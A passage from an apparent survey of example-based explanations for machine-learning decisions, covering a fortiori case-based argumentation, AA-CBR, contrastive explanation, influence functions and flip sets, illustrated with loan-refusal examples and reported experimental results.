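If those facts were enough before, the same facts or stronger ones should be enough now. Suppose a lender trained its model on its loan officers' past decisions, including these three:

| Precedent | Factors for refusal | Factors for approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed payments, high debt | steady job | refused |
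| 2 | missed payments | steady job, savings | approved |
| 3 | short credit history, high debt | savings | refused |

Ana has missed payments, a high debt, a short credit history and a steady job. The applicant in Precedent 1 was refused despite having a steady job. Ana has both of that applicant's factors for refusal and nothing in her favour except her own steady job, so the precedent requires a refusal.

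Beth has missed payments, a short credit history, a steady job and savings. No precedent forces a decision about her. Precedent 2 would force an approval if she didn't have a short credit history. Precedents 1 and 3 don't force a refusal, because Beth doesn't have high debt and has one point in her favour that each of those applicants lacked.

The rule also applies to quantities. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 30-year-old with 5 prior offences who was classified as likely to reoffend. If being younger and having more prior offences both count towards high risk, that case requires the same classification for a 24-year-old with 10 prior offences.

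This approach assumes that each factor favors the same decision regardless of the other factors. In an old counterexample that van Woerkom and colleagues repeat, rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go. A model that has learned such combinations will make decisions that these rules cannot represent properly.

### Arguing about a refusal

Suppose the lender's model refuses Beth. Prakken and Ratsma explain such a decision with a game between a proponent, who defends it, and an opponent. They don't need to see inside the model, only its output, the training data and the direction in which each factor counts. For Beth, the game could go like this:

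1. The proponent cites precedent 1, a refusal. This must be a "best" precedent, meaning that no other refusal differs from Beth's case in only some of the same relevant ways.
2. The opponent can object that Beth has no high debt, that she has savings, or that precedent 2 was an approval.
3. The proponent answers that Beth's short credit history takes the place of the high debt, and that it also cancels out her savings.
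4. With those two changes, precedent 1 becomes a refusal of someone exactly like Beth, which answers the objection from precedent 2.

The explanation is the proponent's winning strategy, which contains an answer to every objection the opponent could make. In Beth's case, it shows that her refusal follows from precedent if a short credit history is as serious as a high debt and also outweighs savings. The rules allow the proponent to use her short history twice. The proponent could also have won on different assumptions, by starting from precedent 3 and arguing that Beth's missed payments replace the high debt and outweigh her steady job.

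An approval would have been just as easy to defend. The proponent would cite precedent 2, and the opponent would point to Beth's short credit history. Beth has no extra factor to offset it, but the rules let the proponent give an empty reply, asserting that the difference doesn't matter. Prakken and Ratsma prove that, because empty replies are allowed, the proponent always has a winning strategy if some past case with the same outcome shares a factor favouring that outcome. This holds even when the precedents force the opposite outcome, though the proponent then has to accept a contradiction among the precedents.

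They regard an empty reply as the weakest kind. That is debatable in Beth's case, since the approval needs only one assumption and the refusal needs two.

Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, objects that an earlier version of the model lists every permitted reply without showing which one succeeded, so the reader has to work out the real reason. He suggests grouping factors by the issue they concern. In a trade secrets dispute, bribing an employee can substitute for deceiving the owner, because both are improper ways to get the secret. By that standard the argument against Beth is poor, because a short credit history and a high debt concern different issues, namely her track record and her ability to repay.

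### Contradictory precedents in real data

Prakken and Ratsma tested their model on three public datasets: edible and poisonous mushrooms, telecom customers who stayed or left, and applicants to master's programmes. They used correlations with the outcome to decide which way each feature counts. Then they explained each case, using all the others as possible precedents.

| | Mushrooms | Telecom customers | Admissions |
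|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Cases for which no precedent forces the opposite outcome | 98.8% | 48.4% | 79.8% |
| Cases to remove to end all contradictions | 0.3% | 11.4% | 3.2% |
| Cases for which a precedent forces the actual outcome | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Average number of best precedents | 82 | 77 | 106 |

For just over half of the telecom customers, a precedent forced the wrong outcome. In the admissions data, one applicant's scores were all at least as high as an admitted applicant's, but all lower than a rejected applicant's. Such contradictions become more common as the data grow. In a random sample of 500 telecom customers, 84.2% of cases had no contradictions.

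Prakken and Ratsma do not find the telecom result surprising, since customers have different preferences. The result also points to a weakness in the legal analogy. A precedent carries weight because a court decided it and ought to treat similar cases alike, but customers have no obligation to follow one another in cancelling a phone contract. Similarly, if a lender's file records defaults rather than lending decisions, one borrower's default despite a steady job and savings does not justify refusing everyone with weaker finances.

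In *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) also tried using a model's earlier predictions as precedents instead of labelled data. This is closer to the legal idea because it compares a decision with others by the same decision-maker, but the precedents are no longer training examples.

In most cases, a precedent without any relevant difference forced the outcome, so the opponent could at most cite a contradictory case. Prakken and Ratsma trained ordinary classifiers to check whether such precedents were rare for wrong decisions. For the telecom data, a precedent forced 96.9% of the classifier's correct predictions and 93.5% of its incorrect ones. For admissions, the figures were 95.1% and 68.8%. If the classifier was wrong about a telecom customer, that customer would therefore almost always see a seemingly perfect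 precedent for the mistake.

Contradictions between precedents may be more informative. The classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) was 0.89 on telecom customers without contradictory precedents, compared with 0.72 on the rest. Prakken and Ratsma suggest telling users when the precedents conflict, and showing them cases with the opposite outcome even when the game doesn't require any.

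In samples of 500 from each dataset, 344 cases in total had no precedent that forced the actual outcome. Only one of them needed an empty reply whichever best precedent the proponent cited. Prakken and Ratsma find this encouraging, but the experiments let any favourable difference make up for any unfavourable one, and with around 20 features the proponent can nearly always find a favourable one. In one example, a telecom customer had been a member three months less than the customer in the precedent, which made him more likely to leave. The differences offered to compensate included being male and paying by bank transfer.

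The long lists of best precedents are also a problem, because whoever writes the explanation can choose among dozens of cases. One remedy might be to cite only landmark cases, which set a new precedent rather than follow from another case. Van Woerkom and colleagues found that relatively few landmarks forced almost all the other outcomes in data from COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict reoffending.

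### Letting the argument make the decision

In Beth's case the decision came first and the argument afterwards. Abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR) uses the argument to reach the decision. Čyras, Satoh and Toni (2016), in *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. Choose a default outcome, and represent it as a case with no features.
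2. Let each past case attack more general cases with the opposite outcome. A case is more general if it has only some of the attacker's features. The attack doesn't count if a third case lies between the two and has the attacker's outcome.
3. Let the new case attack every past case that has a feature the new case lacks.
4. Accept all the cases that nothing attacks, and reject the cases they attack. Then accept any case whose attackers have all been rejected, and continue in the same way.
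5. If the default case is accepted, give the default outcome. Otherwise give the opposite one.

In one example, Bob wants to know whether he can charge £800 to £900 a month for a small en-suite room in an open-plan flat with a gym. The default answer is yes. A small room in the data had a rent outside that range, which counts against the default. But a small en-suite room and a small room in an open-plan flat both had rents within the range. No other case counts against those two, so they defeat the objection and the answer stays yes.

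The explanation is a dispute tree, which lays out the default, the objections to it and the replies. In one tree for Bob, the default is that the rent is reasonable, the objection is that a small room had a different rent, and the reply is that a small en-suite room had a rent in the range.

Adding a past case of a small, en-suite, open-plan room whose rent was outside the range changes the answer to no. The new case defeats both of the cases that favoured Bob, so the original objection stands. It is also the single nearest case, meaning that Bob's room has every feature of the new case and shares no more features with any other past case. Čyras and colleagues prove that a single nearest case always determines the outcome, whatever the default. In this example, the new case would give the same answer if it were the only one in the data, and removing it would reverse the answer. The rest of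 the tree shows which simpler comparisons it overrode.

Horty's rule would treat these data differently. Suppose the question were whether a room can fetch at least £800, and en-suite and open-plan both counted in its favour. The "yes" for the small en-suite room would then require a "yes" for the small, en-suite, open-plan room, so the "no" recorded for that room would be a contradiction. AA-CBR treats that "no" as an exception and follows it.

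Exceptions make sense when features interact. In Bob's actual question, an en-suite bathroom and an open-plan flat together might push the rent above £900. AA-CBR can also represent a jogger who stays at home in rain or in heat but goes out when it is both hot and raining. But if a record is wrong, AA-CBR may follow it as though it were an exception, because it recognises contradictions only between cases with identical features.

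Prakken and Ratsma also object that AA-CBR discards any past case with a feature that the new case lacks, even if that feature counted against the outcome. For example, if a room beside a motorway fetched £800, that is especially good evidence that a similar room on a quiet street would too, but AA-CBR ignores it.

### AA-CBR on tables and images

AA-CBR originally needed hand-picked yes-or-no features. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, take these features from the splits in a decision tree, such as "aged 21 or under". On the COMPAS data, AA-CBR predicted reoffending with 66.3% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for an ordinary decision tree. On simulated welfare claims, both methods were more than 99% accurate.

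After this conversion, many people had identical features but opposite outcomes. Merging each such group into one case with the majority outcome worked best. On COMPAS, this gave an average accuracy of 64.1% across settings, compared with 49.1% when the contradictions stayed in. So a "past case" in one of these dispute trees may stand for a group of people, some of whom had the opposite outcome.

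de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, extend AA-CBR to images. A neural network finds the objects in a picture and labels their shape, size, material and colour. AA-CBR then uses those labels as features. In a small example, the default is class 0 and the new picture contains a large cylinder, a large cube and another cube. A past picture with a large cylinder belonged to another class, which challenges the default. One with a large cylinder and a large cube belonged to class 0, which defeats the challenge. Two others drop out because they contain a small sphere and the new picture doesn't.

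The experiment used CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes with a misleading pattern in the training and validation pictures. For instance, all the large cubes in one class are grey in those pictures, but they can be any colour in the test pictures. A system that has learned "grey" instead of "large cube" will do worse on the test. The table shows accuracy on two versions, one with three classes and one with six.

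| Method | Three classes, validation | Three classes, test | Six classes, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ordinary image network) | 59.0% | 48.7% | 29.4% |
| Same object finder, then a neural network | 55.0% | 53.0% | 58.3% |
| Same object finder, then learned logical rules | 66.9% | 68.8% | 15.8% |
| AA-CBR on detected objects | 75.6% | 75.1% | 62.9% |
| NS-CL (object finder and neural reasoning) | 98.9% | 82.4% | 91.3% |

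AA-CBR lost almost no accuracy between validation and test, which suggests that the trap had little effect on it. NS-CL lost 16 points on the three-class version but was still more accurate than AA-CBR, and it was much more accurate on the six-class version. De Olim Gaul and colleagues think that training its parts together may have helped.

AA-CBR is slow and hard to follow with many cases, so de Olim Gaul and colleagues grouped the training pictures into clusters and used the cluster centres as cases. Their largest model had more than 900 cases. The debate between cases produces the decision, but the cases are averages, like the cluster centres in Su and colleagues' wrapper boxes. AA-CBR also chooses between only two outcomes at a time, so to handle several classes they chain models together, each of which separates one class from all those that remain.

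### Is an unused justification an explanation?

A dispute tree from AA-CBR shows how the system got from its features to its decision, but the argument about Beth does not show how the model reached its decision. Prakken and Ratsma accept this, and write that their explanation "can fully deviate from the way the prediction model works". In their view, it shows how a different, more interpretable model can justify the decision.

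The proponent cites Precedent 1 only because of its factors and outcome, so the precedent might have had no influence on Beth's refusal. Conversely, an approved applicant may be among the strongest supporting examples for a refusal, but the proponent could never open with an approval.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If a separate explanatory model is less accurate than the original, it may lead users to doubt correct decisions, and if it is just as accurate, the original is unnecessary. Prakken and Ratsma reply that their game makes no predictions. It takes the decision as given and shows which assumptions would justify it, so a user who rejects those assumptions has grounds to criticise the decision. They think the only way to find out whether interpretable models would be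 better is to develop and test both approaches.

Their reply answers Rudin's objection but makes the explanation less informative. Since the proponent can win for practically any decision, Beth learns nothing from the lender's side winning. She does learn what the lender would have to believe to defend the refusal with precedents, which is useful if she wants to argue with the lender. The explanation doesn't show whether the model treats her short credit history that way.

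The lender could partly check this by running the model on a made-up applicant who matches precedent 1 but has a short credit history instead of high debt. If the model approves that applicant, it doesn't treat the two as equally serious, and the argument misdescribes the model. The game already requires access to the model's outputs, so this check would take almost no extra work.

Another option is to use the game itself to make the decision. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2026) do this in *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* and report results comparable to decision trees on some tasks. They drop the empty replies. In the simpler of their two versions, favourable differences make up for unfavourable ones only if their total importance is more than three times as great. The importance scores come from another classifier that is hard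 to interpret, so the method still relies partly on an opaque model.

Under these rules, precedent 1 would justify refusing Beth only if a short credit history were more than three times as important as high debt and savings together. Precedent 3 would set a similar condition for her missed payments. An approval based on precedent 2 would fail because nothing makes up for her short history. If neither refusal argument succeeded, the system would use the more common outcome in the data. Peters and colleagues see some value in such failures because they show that precedent doesn't settle the case.

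## How do training examples explain why one decision was made rather than another?

The argument over Beth was about whether to refuse or approve her, so facts that bore equally on both outcomes never came up. Explanations outside the law work much the same way. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, and whether an answer is good can depend on which alternative that is.

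### Causes that both outcomes share

*Contrastive Explanation* (Lipton, 1990) gave a condition that computer scientists have often borrowed. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton applies this to a famine in India, where there was a drought and the government had no food reserves. The drought explains why the famine came that year rather than in other years. It does not explain why the famine struck India rather than another country with the same drought, but the lack of reserves might.

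A simpler account would explain the fact by itself and add that the fact ruled out the foil. Lipton objects that the choice of foil would then make no difference. The high altitude of a race may explain why Johnson beat Christie but not why he beat Williams, who also runs well at altitude. A plain list of supporting examples has the same weakness. If a lender refuses a loan, the same list would have to explain both why it refused rather than granting the loan and why it refused rather than offering a smaller one.

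The computer scientist Tim Miller later formalized this idea using structural causal models, sets of equations that determine each variable's value from the values of others. Roughly, his contrastive cause is a pair of different values for the same variable. The actual value is part of the cause of the fact, and the other value would be part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical setting. In the five-borrower example, the variable could be whether the lender's file contains B. B's presence is part of the cause of the refusal, and its absence would be part of the cause of an approval. C could qualify only in a setting where other borrowers are missing too.

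*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) follows Miller in distinguishing a foil from a surrogate. A foil is another outcome for the same case, such as approval for an applicant who was rejected. A surrogate is what happened in a different case, such as the approval of her neighbour.

The same model, trained on the same file, decided both the applicant's case and her neighbour's, so every past borrower is in the history of both decisions. By Lipton's condition, no borrower's presence in the file can explain why the lender refused her and approved her neighbour. The difference must lie in their applications. But Lipton thinks that people who ask about someone else are often really asking what would have had to be different in their own case, and the training file can be part of the answer to that question.

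### The nearest case with the other outcome

Suppose the five borrowers have these outcomes and distances from the applicant:

| Past case | Contribution to refusal | Outcome | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9 | defaulted | 0.8 |
| B | +0.6 | repaid | 0.9 |
| C | +0.3 | defaulted | 0.2 |
| D | −0.8 | repaid | 0.3 |
| E | −0.5 | defaulted | 0.7 |

The easiest contrast to produce is with the most similar borrower who had the other outcome, which here is borrower D. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) define this case as the nearest training case whose label differs from the model's decision. They prefer it to an invented case because the latter may describe a person who could not exist.

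On Lipton's account, a close match helps because comparing two cases holds fixed everything they share, including similarities that the person asking doesn't know about. If the applicant and D differ only in their missed payments, she has a good idea where to look for the explanation, but she learns very little if they differ in twelve ways. Lipton leaves open how to explain a contrast with several differences, especially when some offset others.

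Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend this method only where cases with different outcomes lie close together. They would list the important features instead where the outcomes are well separated, and withhold the explanation where the model has seen too few similar cases. Their experiments confirmed that the nearest opposite case tends to be closer when the outcomes are more mixed.

D can show the applicant what a similar borrower who repaid looked like, but D opposes the refusal and so did not contribute to it. The lender should also check that the model would approve D, because the definition uses D's recorded outcome and a model can misclassify its own training examples. With three or more possible outcomes, the lender would also have to find the nearest case with the foil's label, rather than the nearest case with any different label.

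### The gap between two scores

A model with several possible outcomes scores each one and picks the highest. Jacovi and colleagues explain the difference between the scores of the decision made (the fact) and the alternative (the foil), because the model ranks the fact above the foil exactly when that difference is positive. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) traces the same difference to concepts that the model represents.

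An influence function can trace the difference to training examples. For decision $a$ and foil $b$, let $M=s_a-s_b$ be the gap between their scores for the new case. Using the earlier estimate of how the parameters move when example $z$ is deleted, the support that $z$ gives to $a$ over $b$ is

$$I_{a,b}(z)=-\tfrac1n\,\nabla M(x_{\text{new}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=I_a(z)-I_b(z)$$

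$I_a$ and $I_b$ are the same calculation applied to each score separately. A positive result means that deleting $z$ would narrow the gap. A borrower who raises both scores equally gets a result of zero, so the calculation excludes shared causes, as Lipton's condition requires.

Suppose the lender can also offer a smaller loan. Three past borrowers, F, G and H, have these effects on the scores for an applicant it refused:

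| Past case | Refusal | Smaller loan | Full loan | Refusal over smaller loan | Refusal over full loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| G | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| H | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.6 |

Training example F raises the refusal score most, but it does little to explain why an applicant who hoped for a smaller loan was refused one. Example G explains much of that, but it is irrelevant to someone who wanted the full amount. Example H lowers the refusal score, yet it still supports refusal over a smaller loan because it lowers the smaller loan's score even more.

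Influence on the usual logarithmic loss already includes a contrast, though nobody chooses it. If $p_c$ is the probability of outcome $c$, then

$$\nabla\log p_a=\sum_{c\ne a}p_c\,\nabla(s_a-s_c)$$

so the calculation combines the contrasts with all the other outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives the smaller loan a probability of 0.3 and the full loan 0.1, the combined scores are 0.13 for F, 0.21 for G and 0.03 for H. All three count as supporting the refusal, and G comes first. Someone who asks why she didn't get the full loan should see F first, and H on the other side. With only two outcomes there is one possible contrast, so the usual ranking is already the contrastive one.

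Jacovi and colleagues say their framework could handle influential training examples, but they test it only on words and concepts. One of their results shows how much the choice of foil can matter. They used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They removed information about whether all the main words of the second sentence also appeared in the first, then measured how much the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil fell. When the model had answered "follows", the share fell by 0.433 with "neutral" as the foil, but by only 0.006 with "contradicts".

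The training data probably explain this. In the same collection, only about 7% of the sentence pairs with complete overlap were neutral, while 30% were contradictions. The supporting examples that Han and colleagues found for the sentence about the secretary and the manager also had overlapping words. These examples may well explain why the model answered "follows" rather than "neutral", but they probably explain little about why it didn't answer "contradicts".

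### Choosing examples by how the decision looks

AIDE, the method from Nematov and colleagues that sorts examples by effect and label, chooses which groups to show according to what the user thinks of the decision. Within each group, it keeps only examples with unusually large influence, then selects a few that balance influence, similarity to the new case and variety. For the five borrowers, the choice of groups works like this:

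| How the decision looks | Groups shown | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | supporting examples with either label | A, C and B |
| Unclear | supporting examples with the decision's label, opposing examples with the other label | A, C and D |
| Wrong | all four groups | A, B, C, D and E |

Nematov and colleagues leave out opposing examples when the decision looks right, on the grounds that the user already agrees with it. That is reasonable for an engineer who knows the correct answer. But in a lending dispute, the lender thinks the refusal is right and the applicant thinks it is wrong. If the lender chooses whether to show opposing examples, the applicant won't see the ones that counted in her favour.

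Comparing groups of training examples can reveal a pattern that a single list would not show. In one case, a model mistook a photograph of a fish for a dog. The dog pictures that supported this decision contained people, as did the fish pictures that opposed it, but the fish pictures that supported "dog" by contrast did not. Nematov and colleagues inferred that the model treated people as a sign of dogs. They then looked at other fish that the model had mistaken for dogs and found people in those pictures too.

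For a more systematic test, they planted rules in a collection of text messages labelled as spam or not spam. For example, they added 110 French messages and labelled 88 as spam and 22 as not spam. After checking that the model had learned each rule, they used each method to explain decisions that the rule covered. The table gives the share of supporting examples that followed the rule and, after the slash, the share of opposing examples that broke it.

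| Method | French means spam | Short question means spam | Four digits in a row means not spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.99 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.87 |
| Influence functions | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.74 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Datamodels | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| RelatIF | 0.59 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.10 | 0.31 / 0.15 |
| TracIn | 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 0.31 |

AIDE did best overall, but it clearly beat ordinary influence functions on only one rule. RelatIF did badly because the messages that broke the rules had high losses, and RelatIF ranks such examples lower. AIDE also had an advantage that had little to do with influence, because its selection formula gave similarity a weight of 0.8 and influence a weight of 0.2, and a French message resembles other French messages. Nematov and colleagues didn't test a plain similarity search, which might have done nearly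 as well.

Nematov and colleagues also showed AIDE's explanations to 33 volunteers, mostly people with some knowledge of machine learning. By the paper's detailed counts, 31 agreed that the explanation helped them understand a correct prediction, 26 a wrong one and 24 an ambiguous one. All but one said the contrast between groups helped. The volunteers saw no other method, because the team worried that people would guess which one they were supposed to prefer. The study therefore shows that people liked the explanations, but it does not show whether they understood the model better than they would have with a plain list.

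### Removing examples until the decision changes

None of these methods shows that the decision would have been different without the examples it picks. A flip set does show this. In the lender's file, A and B are each a flip set, since removing either one reverses the refusal, but C alone is not. D, the nearest borrower with the other outcome, can't belong to a minimal flip set here because removing D only strengthens the refusal. An applicant who wants to know how she differs from a similar good payer should see D, and one who wants to know which records her refusal depended on should see A and B.

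Finding the smallest flip set by brute force is impractical. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) describes this method as retraining on every subset that leaves out the chosen number of examples. With 20,000 borrowers, checking pairs alone would take about 200 million training runs.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, use influence functions to narrow the search:

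1. For each training example, estimate how removing it would change the predicted probability for the new case.
2. Sort the examples, starting with those whose removal would do most to weaken the decision.
3. Add up the estimates from the top of the list until the total is enough to change the decision.
4. Return the examples added so far, or report failure if the list runs out.

A slower version then estimates the model's parameters without those examples, recalculates the influences and looks for a smaller set within those examples. It repeats this until it can't shrink the set, which took 2.3 rounds on average. For essay grades, with one way of representing the text, this reduced the average set from 484 examples to 135.

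In one case, the model classified a review as negative, although its writer had praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". The model would have classified it as positive without a single negative training review, which complained of a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". Yang, Jain and Wallace suggest that such a superficial resemblance between reviews might be grounds for overturning the decision.

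### Changing labels instead

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, keep every training example but switch the labels of some. They search in the same way, except that they estimate the effect of switching each label.

Relabelling a training example usually has a larger effect than removing it. If a past borrower defaulted and a logistic regression model gives that outcome a probability $p$, then, to first order, removing the borrower moves the parameters in proportion to $1-p$. Relabelling the borrower as a good payer moves them in the same direction but $1/(1-p)$ times as far, which is ten times as far when $p$ is 0.9. The model already fits this borrower well, so removing the record changes little, but reversing the label would contradict what the model has learned.

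The table shows how often each search proposed a set, and how often changing the data and retraining then changed the decision. Both are percentages of all test cases. All the models are penalized logistic regressions, with text represented either as word counts or by BERT, a language model.

| Data | Input | Removal: set found | Removal: decision changed | Removal: average size | Relabelling: set found | Relabelling: decision changed |
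|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | word counts | 78% | 78% | 151 | 100% | 72% |
| Film reviews | BERT | 79% | 72% | 303 | 100% | 73% |
| Essay grades | word counts | 12% | 11% | 134 | 77% | 40% |
| Essay grades | BERT | 9% | 8% | 135 | 76% | 39% |
| Emotions | word counts | 91% | 91% | 345 | – | – |
| Emotions | BERT | 83% | 71% | 327 | – | – |
| Hate speech | word counts | 67% | 60% | 415 | 99% | 87% |
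| Hate speech | BERT | 53% | 44% | 239 | 99% | 86% |
| Tweets | word counts | 99% | 91% | 177 | 100% | 75% |
| Tweets | BERT | 90% | 68% | 569 | 100% | 68% |
| Loan defaults | financial data | – | – | – | 61% | 49% |

Yang, Xu and Yu searched for small sets of training examples that would flip a prediction if relabelled. For many test cases, the search proposed a set containing fewer than 2% of the training examples, but relabelling changed the decision in only 39% to 87% of cases, depending on the data. For loan defaults, the search found no set at all for 39% of applicants. These results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that relabelling fewer than 2% of the examples "can always flip a prediction".

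When the search found a removal set, that set failed less often, although about a quarter of those for tweets with BERT also failed. The low figures for essays may come from lopsided data, since only the top 10% of essays counted as good. Su and colleagues point out that Yang, Jain and Wallace lowered the decision threshold for hate speech, which was similarly lopsided, but not for essays.

Relabelling is most useful when the labels may be wrong. Yang, Xu and Yu deliberately mislabelled 1,000 of 9,632 training texts about hate speech. The resulting model classified "We will never forget their heroism" as hateful, and correcting the label of one text, "TRUTH NO LIE", fixed the mistake. In another test, they gave loan records one of two meaningless tags and relabelled 90% of the sound borrowers with tag X as defaulters. For misjudged people with tag X, an average of 60% of the flip set came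 from these falsified records, compared with 23% for people with the other tag.

If B's record is correct, though, relabelling B means imagining that B behaved differently. The applicant can't do much with the knowledge that she would have got the loan if someone else had defaulted.

### What a flip set does and does not establish

The size of a flip set gives the applicant some indication of how fragile the decision is. Yang, Jain and Wallace found that more confident predictions tend to have larger flip sets, but that removing a few training examples would still overturn many confident predictions. Yang, Xu and Yu found that mislabelling up to 30% of the data made relabelling sets clearly smaller before it did much harm to the model's accuracy.

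But a small set doesn't prove that a decision was arbitrary. *Most Influential Subset Selection* compares the search for influential sets to the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Both are searches for the worst case. Removing the same number of borrowers at random might not change the refusal, so the lender should also report the result of random removal.

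There may also be several flip sets, such as one containing only A and another containing only B. An applicant who sees only one of them will probably think the other didn't matter. Choosing the smallest set doesn't settle which to show, because both are the same size. If A's record is sound and B's is doubtful, a lender that wants to avoid an argument will prefer to show A. The fair thing would be to show both. When there are three or more outcomes, the lender also has to say which decision the removal leads to, since an applicant who asked about the full loan may not care that the model would have offered a smaller one.

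Lipton would probably not accept every flip set as a contrastive explanation. He discusses why the philosopher David Lewis visited Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. According to Lipton, an invitation from Monash explains this choice if Oxford didn't invite Lewis, but not if both universities did. But suppose both invited him and he would go only where he was invited. Without the Monash invitation, he would have gone to Oxford, so his choice depended on an invitation that doesn't explain it.

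Perhaps B is like the Monash invitation, and D, which favoured approval, is like the Oxford one. Lipton admits that he has no general definition of a counterpart, so his condition doesn't settle whether D cancels B. Either way, it seems useful for someone disputing a refusal to know that it depended on B. But if she sees B without D, she may think the file was more one-sided than it was.

### When to confirm a flip set by retraining

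A lender that wants to tell an applicant "without these borrowers we would have approved you" should first retrain the model without them, unless arithmetic can settle the question. Arithmetic is enough for the five borrowers, whose contributions add up, and for a nearest-neighbour vote on fixed features, where the lender can delete the borrowers and count again.

This check is especially important because the search stops as soon as the estimated total reaches the threshold. The estimated prediction is then only just on the other side, so even a small overestimate can make the set fail. Relabelling sets may fail more often because switching a label changes the model more, and the straight-line estimate is less accurate for larger changes. Yang, Xu and Yu also used only the one-pass search. If a set fails, the lender can add the next few examples and retrain again, though this makes the set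 slightly larger.

For penalized logistic regression, one retraining is enough to test whether removing a set of examples changes a decision, since training on the same data always produces the same model. A neural network can give a different decision when only the random seed changes. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) therefore tests only cases that the network classified correctly with all five seeds, and retrains three times for each set it removes. It also compares the results with those from removing random examples of the same class, since removing any large enough group of defaulters might change a refusal.

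If the lender only wants a list of records to check for errors, it can skip the retraining, because a wrong label is worth correcting even if doing so wouldn't change this decision.

### Redundant data and very large flip sets

Su and colleagues looked for flip sets for their wrapper boxes, the simple models that make decisions from a language model's representations. Their search removes training examples that share the decision's label in batches and refits the wrapper until the decision changes, then tries to shrink the set. They compared this with both searches from Yang, Jain and Wallace, applied to a logistic regression on the same representations. The median size covers only the sets whose removal changed the decision.

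| Model and search | ToxiGen: set found | ToxiGen: decision changed | ToxiGen: median size | e-SNLI: set found | e-SNLI: decision changed | e-SNLI: median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, fast search | 27.5% | 27.1% | 51 | 89.8% | 0.4% | 76,447 |
| Logistic regression, slow search | 27.5% | 26.5% | 33 | 89.8% | 0.1% | 2 |
| Decision tree | 12.0% | 12.0% | 24 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 89 |
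| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 100% | 211 | 100% | 100% | 78 |
| Clustering | 100% | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 100% | 140,523 |

Nearest neighbours did best, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Each search was run on a different model, and some models' decisions are easier to change than others'. Yang, Jain and Wallace designed their method for two outcomes, and e-SNLI has three, so pushing the chosen answer's probability below one half doesn't change the decision if each of the other two answers is still less probable. The tree did badly because the search covered only the examples in the new case's leaf, which were often too few to change the outcome.

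The median for clustering is 140,523, about a quarter of the sentence pairs in e-SNLI. Su and colleagues explain that most examples in a cluster have the same label, so the search has to remove a great many of them before examples with other labels can outweigh those that remain.

Redundancy has the same effect in a nearest-neighbour vote. Suppose the lender uses the five nearest borrowers, and 40 defaulters are closer to the applicant than the third-nearest good payer. When the lender deletes the closest defaulter, another joins the vote. The refusal stands until the lender has deleted 38 of the 40, leaving two defaulters and three good payers in the vote. In the earlier example with seven borrowers, only three defaulters were closer than the third-nearest good payer, so deleting one was enough.

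Models that learn parameters behave similarly, because near-copies of a deleted borrower still affect the parameters in much the same way. *Finding Most Influential Sets* describes this masking.

A very large flip set usually means that the decision follows a common pattern in the data, not that the training examples were unimportant. The applicant can't read 38 files, and a list of the top ten would leave out most of the set. The lender could describe what the 38 have in common and show her one or two typical files, as long as it makes clear that deleting only those files would not have got her the loan.

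## Must a decision be reproduced from its supporting examples before contrast is useful?

A lender can confirm that B is a flip set by deleting B's record and retraining the model, without showing that the supporting borrowers would produce the refusal by themselves. One might object that comparing the examples for and against a decision is worth little until someone has reproduced the decision from the supporting ones.

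Nobody seems to have defended or attacked in print the exact claim that a decision must be reproduced from its supporting examples before contrast is useful. Schoenegger and Roth come closest to defending it when they explain why they score selections of examples. They argue that a local explanation holds only while the model keeps its original prediction, and that a selected set "may instead support an entirely different decision". But they discuss only examples meant to support a prediction, and explicitly leave aside examples chosen because they would change it.

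*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) contains a related idea about inputs. If a counterfactual is the nearest case with a different decision, every nearer case must get the original decision, and one can test this. The same reasoning applies to training data. If the smallest flip set has 38 borrowers, removing any 37 borrowers must leave the refusal unchanged.

### Why reproduction might have to come first

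One argument is that anyone who asks why something happened assumes that it did. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton's view that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". Someone who asks why a vehicle took road A rather than another road assumes that it took road A. Likewise, someone who asks "why refusal rather than approval?" assumes a refusal, so examples that would have produced an approval seem to explain something that never happened.

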